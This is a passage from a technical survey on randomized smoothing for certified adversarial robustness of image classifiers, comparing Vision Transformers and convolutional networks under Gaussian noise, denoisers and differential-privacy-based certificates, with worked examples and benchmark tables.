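No proof that uses only the vote shares p_A and p_B can certify a radius larger than R. For any δ longer than R, there is a base classifier that returns A in one half-space and B in the other and has exactly these vote shares at x, but whose smoothed version no longer returns A at x + δ. Certifying a larger radius requires more information, such as the votes under a second noise distribution.

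For a particular network, the true radius can be much larger than the certified one. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional classifier that returns B on an interval centred on x and A everywhere else. Suppose the noisy input lands inside the interval 45% of the time. A then wins with 55%, and the formula certifies a radius of only 0.13σ. Moving x in either direction makes B less likely, so g returns A everywhere and its true radius is infinite. For a two-class linear classifier, in contrast, the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

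### The same theorem as a Lipschitz bound

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, gave a shorter proof. Let p_c(x) be the vote share of class c at x. They showed that Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ in x for any f. A perturbation δ can thus lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount, so the gap between them cannot close before ‖δ‖₂ reaches R.

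Applying Φ⁻¹ to the vote share can make the certified radius much larger. Salman and colleagues also bound the vote share itself, which has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ. With p_A = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, that bound certifies a radius of 0.31. The best possible constant for the raw share is half as large and certifies 0.61, while the bound on Φ⁻¹(p_A) certifies 1.16.

Both proofs use only the set of images on which f returns each class, so f may contain attention, layer normalisation or any other operation. Self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, which is a serious obstacle for proofs that work layer by layer but does not matter here, because the bound comes from the noise. The architecture affects only the size of the certificate, through how consistently the network recognises noisy images.

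### The certification procedure

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. In most of their experiments they used the following settings.

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as a guess for A.
2. Run f on n = 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes k for that class.
3. Compute the Clopper-Pearson lower bound. This is the vote share at which k or more votes out of n would occur with probability exactly α = 0.001.
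4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the class that leads in a small sample often does so partly by chance, and reusing those votes would overstate its share. If the first step guesses the wrong class, the procedure abstains unless the large sample is also misleading, because only the true winner can have a share above one half. The whole procedure returns a false certificate with probability at most α.

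If σ = 0.5 and 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the same class, the lower bound is 0.9890, Φ⁻¹(0.9890) is 2.290, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.290 = 1.145. Using the observed share of 0.99 instead would give 1.163, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by less than 2%. The table applies the same calculation to other counts.

| Votes out of 100,000 | Lower bound on p_A | Radius at σ = 0.5 |
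|---|---|---|
| 50,400 | 0.4991 | abstains |
| 60,000 | 0.5952 | 0.120 |
| 90,000 | 0.8970 | 0.632 |
| 99,000 | 0.9890 | 1.145 |
| 99,900 | 0.99865 | 1.500 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.906 |

The last 100 votes add 0.41 to the radius, nearly as much as the 30,000 votes between the second and third rows.

### The ceiling on the radius and the choice of σ

Even a unanimous vote certifies no more than 1.906 at these settings. After n identical votes the lower bound is α^(1/n), because a class with that share would win all n votes with probability α. A base classifier that returned A for every possible input would have an infinite true radius, and the procedure would still report 1.906. Raising the ceiling by more sampling soon becomes impractical:

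| Radius as a multiple of σ | Radius at σ = 0.5 | Unanimous votes needed (α = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 301 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5,114 |
| 4 | 2.0 | about 218,000 |
| 5 | 2.5 | about 24 million |

Increasing σ is the practical way to certify larger radii, because the ceiling on the radius rises in proportion to σ. But more noise also hides more of the image, so the network makes more mistakes and the votes become less decisive. Cohen and colleagues measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer residual network, trained separately for each noise level. The table shows certified robust accuracies, with the ceiling for 100,000 votes in the last column.

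| σ | ε = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 14% | 8% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 17% | 14% | 3.81 |

Certified accuracy drops to zero once ε passes the ceiling, even if the votes are unanimous on many images. No noise level is best at every ε. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 makes certificates at ε = 1.5 possible but lowers accuracy on unperturbed images by 30 points. A user has to choose one σ, so no single classifier achieves the best entry in every column.

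The theorem also holds for a network trained without noise, but the certificates are usually worthless. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed a residual network on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. The smoothed network correctly classified and certified 63.4% of images at radius 0 after training on noisy images, but 8.4% after ordinary training. Smoothed ViTs, covered in the next section, also need either training on noisy images or a denoiser in front of them.

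### What the noise does to a ViT's tokens

In a ViT, each patch xⁱ receives its own piece ηⁱ of the noise, and its token changes by ηⁱE. This change is Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance σ²EᵀE. (In papers that write tokens as columns, with E on the left, the covariance is σ²EEᵀ.) The noise is independent across tokens unless the patches overlap, in which case neighbouring tokens share the noise from the pixels their patches have in common.

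Within one token, the noise is strongest in the directions that E stretches most. E also stretches the attacker's perturbation, which shifts the token by δⁱE. The whole sequence shifts by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations of the noise in token space. Multiplying E by ten would enlarge the shift and the noise equally, so the spectral norm of E does not appear in the radius. This cancellation fails if someone instead adds noise of equal strength in every direction to the tokens.

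The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. For a 224×224 colour image and σ = 0.5, the noise vector has a typical norm of 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194, or about 13.9 in each patch, while the certificate in the worked example covers perturbations of norm up to 1.145. But the noise is spread over 150,528 independent directions, with a standard deviation of only 0.5 in each. The proof compares the noise and the perturbation only along the perturbation's direction, where a norm of 1.145 amounts to 2.29 standard deviations.

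### The cost of a certificate

Brau and colleagues name two drawbacks of smoothing: heavy computation and a guarantee that is only probabilistic. Certifying one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one graphics card, and they certified only 500 test images. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 validation images at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours. Lin and colleagues needed 123.5 seconds per image for a ViT-B/16 on a newer, faster card.

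Predicting a label without certifying a radius takes much less computation. With 100 noisy copies, a prediction took Cohen and colleagues 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images because the top class's lead was too small to be statistically clear. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a perturbation just inside the certified radius that leaves A's probability barely above one half. The smoothed classifier's true answer is still A, but with a small sample the classifier often abstains because it can't confirm that answer.

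The probabilistic guarantee is a minor drawback by comparison. The failure probability α applies to each image separately and concerns only the random noise, so the guarantee holds for the most difficult image as well as the average one. With α = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 images would have at most ten false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues give a formula that corrects for them, and it lowers a reported certified accuracy of 43% on 10,000 images to 42.8%, with 99.9% confidence. Reducing α to one in a million only lowers the radius in the worked example from 1.145 to about 1.135.

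### Using fewer noisy copies

A user who needs to know only whether the certificate reaches a given ε can often stop sampling early. At σ = 0.5, 40 unanimous votes are enough to certify a radius of 0.5. However, the Clopper-Pearson bound assumes a sample size fixed in advance, and checking it after every vote would raise the probability of a false certificate. Voracek (2024) used confidence sequences, bounds that hold at all sample sizes at once, so the user may stop at any time. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) also describes an earlier method by Chen and colleagues (2022), which searches for a smaller sample that keeps the loss of radius within a set limit.

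Lin and colleagues timed both methods on ImageNet. Voracek's method reduced the time per image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds and changed certified accuracy by less than half a point at every radius they tested. Chen and colleagues' method took 109.9 seconds and lowered certified accuracy by three to five points. Confidence sequences therefore saved about four fifths of the computing time in this test and kept a guarantee for each image.

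Two methods from 2026 save far more computation but weaken the guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote shares from a single run on the clean image. The training targets come from 10,000 noisy runs on each training image. On held-out images, they measure how far the predictions exceed a lower bound on the real vote share, then subtract a fixed allowance from every later prediction. With a very small ViT on Tiny ImageNet, 27.4% of test images were classified correctly and had a positive certified radius, compared with 28.0% with 10,000 noisy runs per image. Preparing the targets takes so much computation that the method yields a net saving only after 50,000 to 100,000 images, or about 200,000 if the alternative is sampling that stops early.

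The allowance is valid for a chosen share of images, only 75% in these main results. It also requires new images to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Images altered by an attacker don't meet this condition, and the attacker could search for a perturbation that makes the second network overestimate the vote. The method is therefore better suited to measuring certified accuracy on a clean test set than to checking images from an untrusted source.

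Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, do cover altered images. They approve a prediction if the network's score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full procedure on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. They guarantee that on average at most 5% of future inputs are both approved and carry a label that an attacker has changed. Since the attacker can also influence the approval, they apply the smoothing theorem to the approval itself and aim for a lower error rate on clean images:

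Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − ε/σ).

For σ = 0.5, this is 1.6% at ε = 0.25, 0.4% at ε = 0.5 and 0.08% at ε = 0.75. Five hundred images are too few to establish a rate of 0.08%, so the basic method has no result at 0.75. With a large ViT behind a denoiser, the method approved 58.6% of ImageNet images at 0.25 and 37.5% at 0.5, while full smoothing certified 79.0% and 68.4%. Approval takes one run of the network and the label takes a vote of 50. The total is 51 runs, compared with 2,000 for full smoothing of their ResNet-50. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the error rate can exceed 5% in particular classes. This may be acceptable for monitoring a large stream of images, but it gives no guarantee for any single approved image.

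Lin and colleagues' own method takes 10.8 seconds per image with a ViT-B/16. It replaces the network near x with a linear approximation, calculates how Gaussian noise would spread that approximation's class scores, and derives a vote share from the result. They present the resulting radii as certificates, but the smoothing theorem requires the votes at x and x + δ to come from the same function, and the linear approximation changes with each image. Their error bound covers a later step of the calculation, not the linear approximation.

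In their own results, the CIFAR-10 network trained without noise reached 8.4% at radius 0 with real votes, but the new method reported 85.4%. On most of the images counted in that 85.4%, the real network returns the correct class on too few noisy copies to give a clear majority, so the theorem certifies nothing there. The 85.4% is an estimate based on a simplified model and cannot count as certified robust accuracy.

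## Vision Transformers under Gaussian noise, with and without a denoiser

A ViT with ordinary training makes a poor base classifier for smoothing, because it misclassifies most noisy images. When Shao and colleagues added noise with σ = 0.25 to ImageNet images, the accuracy of ViT-S/16 fell from 77.6% to 5.0%.

### Training a ViT on noise

The simplest method, which Cohen and colleagues used for residual networks, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every training image and keeps its label. Training a ViT this way is harder. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) had difficulty training one from scratch with a loss that also penalized different predictions on noisy copies of the same image. They suspect that the network struggles to learn what objects look like and to ignore noise at the same time. Training converged smoothly after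 a separate pretraining stage.

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification*, used a pretraining task that needs no labels. They call the method DMAE. For each ImageNet training image, they add noise with σ = 0.25 and hide three quarters of the patches. A ViT processes the noisy patches that remain, and a smaller Transformer uses its output to reconstruct the whole clean image. The loss is the mean squared error over all pixels. After pretraining, they discard the smaller Transformer, attach a linear classifier to the ViT, and fine-tune it on labelled noisy images, separately for each noise level. The fine-tuning loss is

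cross-entropy(F(x + η), y) + λ · KL(F̂(x) ‖ F(x + η)) + μ · H(F̂(x)).

Here F(x + η) is the vector of class probabilities for one noisy copy, and F̂(x) is its average over the noise. The cross-entropy term favours correct labels. The KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, favours agreement between noisy copies. The entropy term H favours confident predictions.

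Agreement between predictions on noisy copies of an image matters most at large radii, because the vote share needed for a certificate approaches 100% as the radius grows. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet for DMAE's ViT-L at σ = 0.5, after fine-tuning with cross-entropy alone and with the full loss.

| Radius | Vote share needed | Cross-entropy alone | Full loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 69.5% | 72.4% |
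| 1.0 | 97.7% | 59.3% | 64.6% |
| 1.5 | 99.87% | 45.8% | 53.7% |

Salman, Yang and colleagues combine adversarial training with noise. They search for the perturbation that most reduces the smoothed classifier's score for the correct class, then train on noisy copies of the perturbed image. In the figures that Lei and colleagues collected for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 27% at 2.0. Two of the ViT methods described below include a similar adversarial step. Yan and colleagues also trained a very small ViT on pixel noise, as a baseline for the construction in the next section.

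### Denoised smoothing

Training on noise changes the classifier, which is inconvenient for anyone who wants to keep a large pretrained model as it is. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced an alternative that leaves the classifier alone:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image.
2. Pass the noisy image through a denoiser, a network whose output is an image of the same size.
3. Give that image to the pretrained classifier and record its label.
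4. Repeat with new noise, count the votes, and compute the radius as before.

The smoothing theorem allows any base classifier, so the denoiser and the pretrained network together can serve as f. A poor denoiser makes the votes less decisive and the certified radii smaller, but the certificates remain valid because the proof assumes nothing about the denoiser's quality.

The denoiser can learn to reproduce the clean pixels, using a squared-error loss, or to make the classifier's prediction on the denoised image match its prediction on the clean one. The second option, called stability training, gives better certificates but trains the denoiser for one particular classifier.

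In its first results, denoised smoothing with a ResNet-50 certified 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, 14% at 1.0 and 6% at 1.5. A ResNet-50 trained directly on noisy images reached 49%, 37% and 29% at the same radii.

### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, learn to remove Gaussian noise of many different strengths. Lee (2021) used one as the denoiser and reached a certified accuracy of 41% at an l2 radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) raised this to 71% with better diffusion models and a large pretrained Transformer, without training any new models.

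The only technical step is to match two descriptions of noise. Smoothing adds noise to an image at full contrast and produces x + η. A diffusion model expects an image that fades as the noise grows:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where each entry of ε has standard deviation 1 and t, the timestep, sets the amount of noise. (The number α_t is unrelated to the failure probability α of a certificate.) Multiplying x + η by √α_t produces the right amount of image and noise with variance α_t σ². This equals the expected 1 − α_t exactly when

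σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

The diffusion models take pixel values from −1 to 1, so a noise level on the usual 0 to 1 scale doubles before it enters the formula. The customary noise levels then correspond to these settings:

| σ on the 0 to 1 scale | σ in the formula | α_t | Factor √α_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.447 |

For each noisy copy, Carlini and colleagues find the timestep with the required α_t, multiply the copy by √α_t, run the diffusion model once, and classify the result. They then halve the certified radius to express it on the 0 to 1 scale.

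Image generators normally run a diffusion model hundreds of times. Each run estimates the clean image, then mixes it with the current image and fresh noise to produce a slightly less noisy image for the next run. Carlini and colleagues stop after the first estimate. This saves time and avoids adding noise that destroys information about the original image.

For ImageNet, they used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and BEiT-large, a ViT with 305 million parameters and 88.6% clean accuracy. They certified 1,000 images with 10,000 noisy copies each:

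| σ | ε = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

With 10,000 noisy copies of an image, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.2σ, which explains the zero accuracies at larger radii. The certified accuracy of 71.1% was 14 points above the best earlier result at the same radius. At a radius of 3.0, however, an ensemble of convolutional networks trained on noisy images had already reached 23.4%.

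For CIFAR-10, they combined a 50-million-parameter diffusion model with a ViT-B/16 that had 97.9% clean accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet-21k (14 million images). They also tested a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned both classifiers on denoised images. The table gives the best certified accuracy over the three noise levels.

| Classifier behind the denoiser | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
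|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Wide-ResNet | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |

A diffusion model used this way is just a denoiser, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its advantage over earlier denoisers to the range of noise levels it is trained on. They trained denoisers for CIFAR-10 on different noise levels and measured a ViT's accuracy on the denoised images. At σ = 0.5, the ViT's accuracy was 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range of a diffusion model. Training on other noise levels evidently helps even when the denoiser is used at only one.

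### ViTs and convolutional networks behind a denoiser

Shao and colleagues used denoised smoothing to test whether ViTs also have higher certified accuracy than convolutional networks. They trained a separate convolutional denoiser for each of several published ImageNet classifiers, using the stability loss for 25 epochs, and certified the classifiers at σ = 0.25. DeiT is a ViT trained on ImageNet alone with strong data augmentation, and ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows several design choices from Transformers.

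| Classifier | Parameters | Extra training images | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S/16 | 22M | none | 63.5% | 44.8% | 26.0% |
| ViT-S/16 | 49M | 14M | 59.4% | 39.7% | 20.4% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 22M | none | 40.4% | 30.4% | 18.2% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50M | none | 51.6% | 34.8% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 25M | none | 45.8% | 26.8% | 12.7% |

DeiT-S/16 and ResNet-50 are the fairest comparison because they are about the same size and neither was trained on extra images. DeiT's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 is 18 points higher, and size and extra data cannot explain this gap. ViT-S/16 is larger than DeiT and was trained on extra images, but it did worse.

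As in the attack experiments, each classifier had its own training recipe, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture. The classifiers also used separate denoisers. Shao and colleagues found it harder to train a denoiser for a ResNet than for ViT-S/16, and their 26.8% for ResNet-50 is below the 33% reported in *Denoised Smoothing*, so part of the ResNet's deficit probably comes from its denoiser. Transformers did not always do better, since T2T-ViT-14 fell behind ResNet-50 at the smallest radius. The ConvNeXt percentages are all multiples of 0.4, which suggests that they come from only 250 test images and have a sampling error of about six points.

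In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Carlini and colleagues, the ViT and the Wide-ResNet received images denoised by the same diffusion model, which avoids the problem of separate denoisers. Before fine-tuning, the ViT led by 7.3 points at a radius of 0.5. After fine-tuning on denoised images, its lead shrank to 1.7 points, and the Wide-ResNet was slightly ahead at 0.75 and 1.0. The ViT had more than twice as many parameters and had been trained on millions of additional images, so this is weak evidence for an architectural advantage.

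Pretraining can make a larger difference than the choice between DeiT and ResNet-50. Wu and colleagues compared two ViT-B encoders, one pretrained with DMAE and the other with the same kind of masking but no noise. They froze both encoders and trained only a linear layer on top. At σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 45.3% with the DMAE encoder and 13.3% with the other.

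*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) tested ViT-B/16 with eight sets of pretrained weights and found that those from CLIP, which learns from images and captions, were especially vulnerable to Gaussian noise. The main cause was the mean and standard deviation used to normalise the pixels. Replacing CLIP's constants with those of an older network, Inception, made the CLIP models more robust. On this evidence, how a network is trained and how its inputs are preprocessed matter more under noise than whether it uses attention.

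### How denoisers fail

At high noise, many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one. A diffusion model trained with squared error estimates the average of these possibilities. The average is blurred, and small or low-contrast parts of an object can vanish from it. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the denoised image as

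x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂),

where ε is the actual noise, scaled to standard deviation 1, and ε̂ is the model's estimate of it. Any error in the estimate is thus multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised versions rose clearly with the noise level. The classifier receives images unlike those it learned from, which Hedayatnia and colleagues call a covariate shift.

Running the diffusion model through all its steps produces sharper images than one-step denoising, but the added detail may belong to a different object. Carlini and colleagues show examples at σ = 1 in which the one-step result is a blurred version of the original and the multi-step result is a realistic picture of something else. They suspect that one-step denoising can also introduce features of the wrong class at very high noise, which would explain their weak results at large radii.

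If the detail added by the denoiser varies between noisy copies, the votes split and the certified radius shrinks. If the detail is consistent, the smoothed classifier may return a wrong label with a large, valid certificate.

One remedy is a better multi-step procedure. Carlini and colleagues tried a sampler that adds no fresh noise and runs the diffusion model 35 times. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, it raised the Wide-ResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but the ViT's only from 50.8% to 54.0%. The blur apparently did little harm to the ViT's accuracy. For the ViT, a gain of three points is hard to justify when denoising takes 35 times as much compute.

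DensePure, by Xiao and colleagues (2022), denoises each noisy copy in several steps and can repeat this to take a vote. Lei and colleagues reran it on ImageNet with five denoising steps. Without the extra vote, it certified fewer images than one-step denoising at every positive radius they tested. A vote over five repetitions raised the share of images it certified at a radius of 0.5 from 57.0% to 64.6%, compared with 61.0% for one-step denoising, but it still certified fewer images than one-step denoising at radii of 1.0 and above.

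*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves a certificate for the multi-step process itself. The method starts from pure noise and treats every guided step as a noisy measurement of the input image. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much a random output can depend on its input, to add up the influence of all the steps and derive a radius, even though later steps adapt to earlier results. The paper reports higher certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet.

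Other remedies fine-tune the classifier and leave the denoiser unchanged. Hedayatnia and colleagues start from random noise, adjust it by gradient steps until the denoised image misleads the classifier as much as possible, and train on the result. They report improved certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, try to avoid training on images that no longer show the labelled object. Their method, FT-CADIS, works as follows:

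1. Create several denoised copies of each training image and classify them.
2. Keep only the copies that the classifier labels correctly. If there are none, keep the one with the highest score for the correct class.
3. Train on the copies that remain.
4. If the classifier labelled every copy correctly, also search for adversarial perturbations around the denoised copies and train on those.

The selection relies on the classifier's own judgement, so it also rejects copies in which the object is intact but hard to recognise. Jang and colleagues therefore repeat the selection at every training step, as the classifier improves. They tested the parts of the method on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1:

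| Fine-tuning on | ε = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All denoised copies | 54.4% | 39.3% | 28.1% | 17.3% |
| All denoised copies, with the adversarial step | 52.4% | 40.4% | 31.2% | 21.9% |
| Selected copies, with the adversarial step (full method) | 48.1% | 40.6% | 32.5% | 23.7% |
| Selected copies, adversarial step applied to every image | 11.2% | 10.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |

Most of the gain at radius 1.5 comes from the adversarial step, and selecting copies adds less than two points. But the adversarial step works only with selection, because applying it to every image reduces the classifier's accuracy almost to chance. The full method also lowers accuracy on unperturbed images by six points, and fine-tuning the classifier cannot recover an object that the denoiser has erased.

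### The highest certified accuracies on ImageNet

Lei and colleagues remove the denoiser in a method they call rRCM. They pretrain a ViT to give similar outputs for two versions of an image that contain the same noise pattern at slightly different strengths, and different outputs for different images. Linking neighbouring noise levels connects a very noisy image to its clean original. They then fine-tune the ViT separately for each noise level.

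The table gives the best certified accuracy over σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, with a dash where the source papers list no figure. FT-CADIS denoises images with the same diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues used, then classifies them with a ViT-B/16.

| Method | Network run on each noisy copy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training (2019) | ResNet-50, 26M parameters | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 15.0% | 12.0% |
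| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | Denoiser and BEiT-large, 857M | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | – | 13.1% |
| DMAE (2022) | ViT-B, 87M | 69.6% | 57.9% | 47.8% | 35.4% | – | 22.5% |
| DMAE (2022) | ViT-L, 304M | 73.6% | 64.6% | 53.7% | 41.5% | – | 27.5% |
| FT-CADIS (2024) | Denoiser and ViT-B, 639M | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% | 30.7% | – |
| rRCM (2025) | ViT, deeper than ViT-B | 64.0% | 51.2% | 40.0% | 32.6% | 25.0% | – |

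DMAE's ViT-L has the highest certified accuracy at every radius for which its result is reported. Jang et al. and Lei et al. present their later methods as the state of the art, but neither includes DMAE in its ImageNet comparison. FT-CADIS beats DMAE's ViT-B at three of the four radii reported for both, using a classifier of the same size plus a denoiser.

Small differences in the table mean little. Most of the ViT figures come from 1,000 test images and the rRCM figures from 500, so a value near 70% has a 95% margin of error of about three or four points. The three highest values at radius 0.5 are within this margin of each other, but DMAE's eight-point lead over FT-CADIS at radius 1.5 is hard to explain by chance. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 appears to have changed little since 2022. In 2026, Zargarbashi and colleagues smoothed a large ViT with a denoiser in front of it and reached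 68.4%.

On CIFAR-10, FT-CADIS reached certified accuracies of 80.3% at radius 0.25, 54.5% at 0.75 and 39.9% at 1.0, all higher than those of the fine-tuned ViT of Carlini and colleagues. At 1.25 and 1.5, however, this large pretrained Transformer reached only 31.6% and 23.5%, while ensembles of much smaller residual networks trained on noise had reached 36.0% and 30.4%.

### The time needed for a certificate

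Lei and colleagues timed several methods on the same type of graphics card. The diffusion methods used a smaller classifier than BEiT-large, so the accuracy of one-step denoising at 0.5 is ten points lower than in the previous table.

| Method | Noisy copies | Time per image | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise | 100,000 | 1 min 20 s | 49.0% | 37.0% | 19.0% |
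| Diffusion denoiser, one step | 10,000 | 3 min 52 s | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% |
| DensePure, five repetitions | 10,000 | 52 min 20 s | 64.6% | 38.4% | 18.4% |
| rRCM, ViT-B | 10,000 | 6 s | 62.6% | 45.2% | 27.0% |
| rRCM, ViT-B | 100,000 | 53 s | 63.0% | 45.6% | 28.0% |
| rRCM, deeper ViT | 100,000 | 1 min 41 s | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The diffusion model takes up most of the time in denoised smoothing. Without it, a ViT-B certified an image about 39 times as fast with the same number of noisy copies. Like rRCM, DMAE runs a single ViT on each copy, so its ViT-B should take about as long as rRCM's. Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image for their ImageNet system at a batch size of 32, but this probably refers to a whole batch. If each noisy copy took 1.5 seconds, one certificate would take more than four hours, whereas Lei and colleagues' timing works out to 0.023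 seconds per copy.

### Choosing the noise level for each image

Each row of the table of best ImageNet figures combines results from up to three noise levels, although a user has to choose one.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, let the noise level σ depend on the image. An attacker might then change σ as well as the label. They prove that the usual certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. To guarantee this, they choose σ with a separate classifier, which they also smooth. If the choice of σ is stable within a radius R_σ and the label at that noise level is stable within R_c, the final certified radius is the smaller of the two. Each smoothed classifier is allotted half of the permitted failure probability.

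The extra vote increases computing time by about 60%. Sun and colleagues report relative improvements over earlier methods that adapt the noise to the image. On CIFAR-10, the improvements are 15.6% at a radius of 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0. On ImageNet, they are 8.6% at 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5. A relative gain of 17.1% would raise a certified accuracy of 40% to about 47%.

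## Adding the noise after the patch embedding

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) proposed PixelDP, which gave the first certificates based on random noise. PixelDP adds noise to either the image or the output of an early layer, then averages the network's scores over many runs. Its proof uses differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics about a database without revealing any one person's record. PixelDP treats the image as the database and a small perturbation as a change to the records.

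### From privacy to a certificate

Papers on differential privacy call its two parameters ε and δ. Those letters already stand for the radius and the perturbation here, so this section writes κ and β instead. A randomized computation M is (κ, β)-private at radius r if, for any two images x and x′ with ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ r and any set T of possible outputs,

P(M(x) ∈ T) ≤ e^κ · P(M(x′) ∈ T) + β.

If κ and β are small, the two images produce nearly the same distribution of outputs.

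Privacy survives any later processing that does not look at the image again. If the noisy output of one layer is private, the final scores are too, however complicated the layers in between. Privacy also limits changes in averages. Let S_j(x) be the average score of class j over the noise, with scores between 0 and 1. This average equals the area under the curve P(score > t) for t from 0 to 1, so applying the definition at every t gives

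S_j(x) ≤ e^κ · S_j(x + δ) + β.

A perturbation can therefore lower the winner's average to no less than (S_A(x) − β)/e^κ. By the same rule with x and x + δ exchanged, it can raise a rival's average to no more than e^κ · S_B(x) + β. Class A keeps its lead if the first value exceeds the second, which gives the certification inequality:

S_A(x) > e^(2κ) · max_{j≠A} S_j(x) + (1 + e^κ) · β.

In practice, a lower confidence bound replaces S_A and upper confidence bounds replace the other averages. The inequality fully accounts for β, so only sampling error can make a certificate false.

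### How much noise

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the layers before it, which is the largest factor by which they can stretch a perturbation. Lecuyer and colleagues use two standard formulas, in which r is the construction radius:

- **Gaussian noise** has standard deviation σ = √(2 ln(1.25/β)) · Δ₂ · r/κ. The sensitivity Δ₂ uses the l2 norm for both pixels and layer outputs, and the formula holds for κ up to 1.
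- **Laplace noise**, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, has scale b = Δ₁ · r/κ and standard deviation √2 · b. The sensitivity Δ₁ uses the l1 norm, the sum of absolute changes. This noise gives β = 0, but only against attackers whose perturbation has an l1 norm of at most r.

With the noise fixed, κ in the Gaussian formula is proportional to the radius. An image's certificate is the largest radius at which the inequality still holds, and it can differ from r.

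The guarantee holds only if no connection carries information about the image around the noise and training does not change the sensitivity of the layers before the noise. During training, the network can enlarge the outputs of those layers until the noise hardly matters. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore rescaled the layers' weights throughout training.

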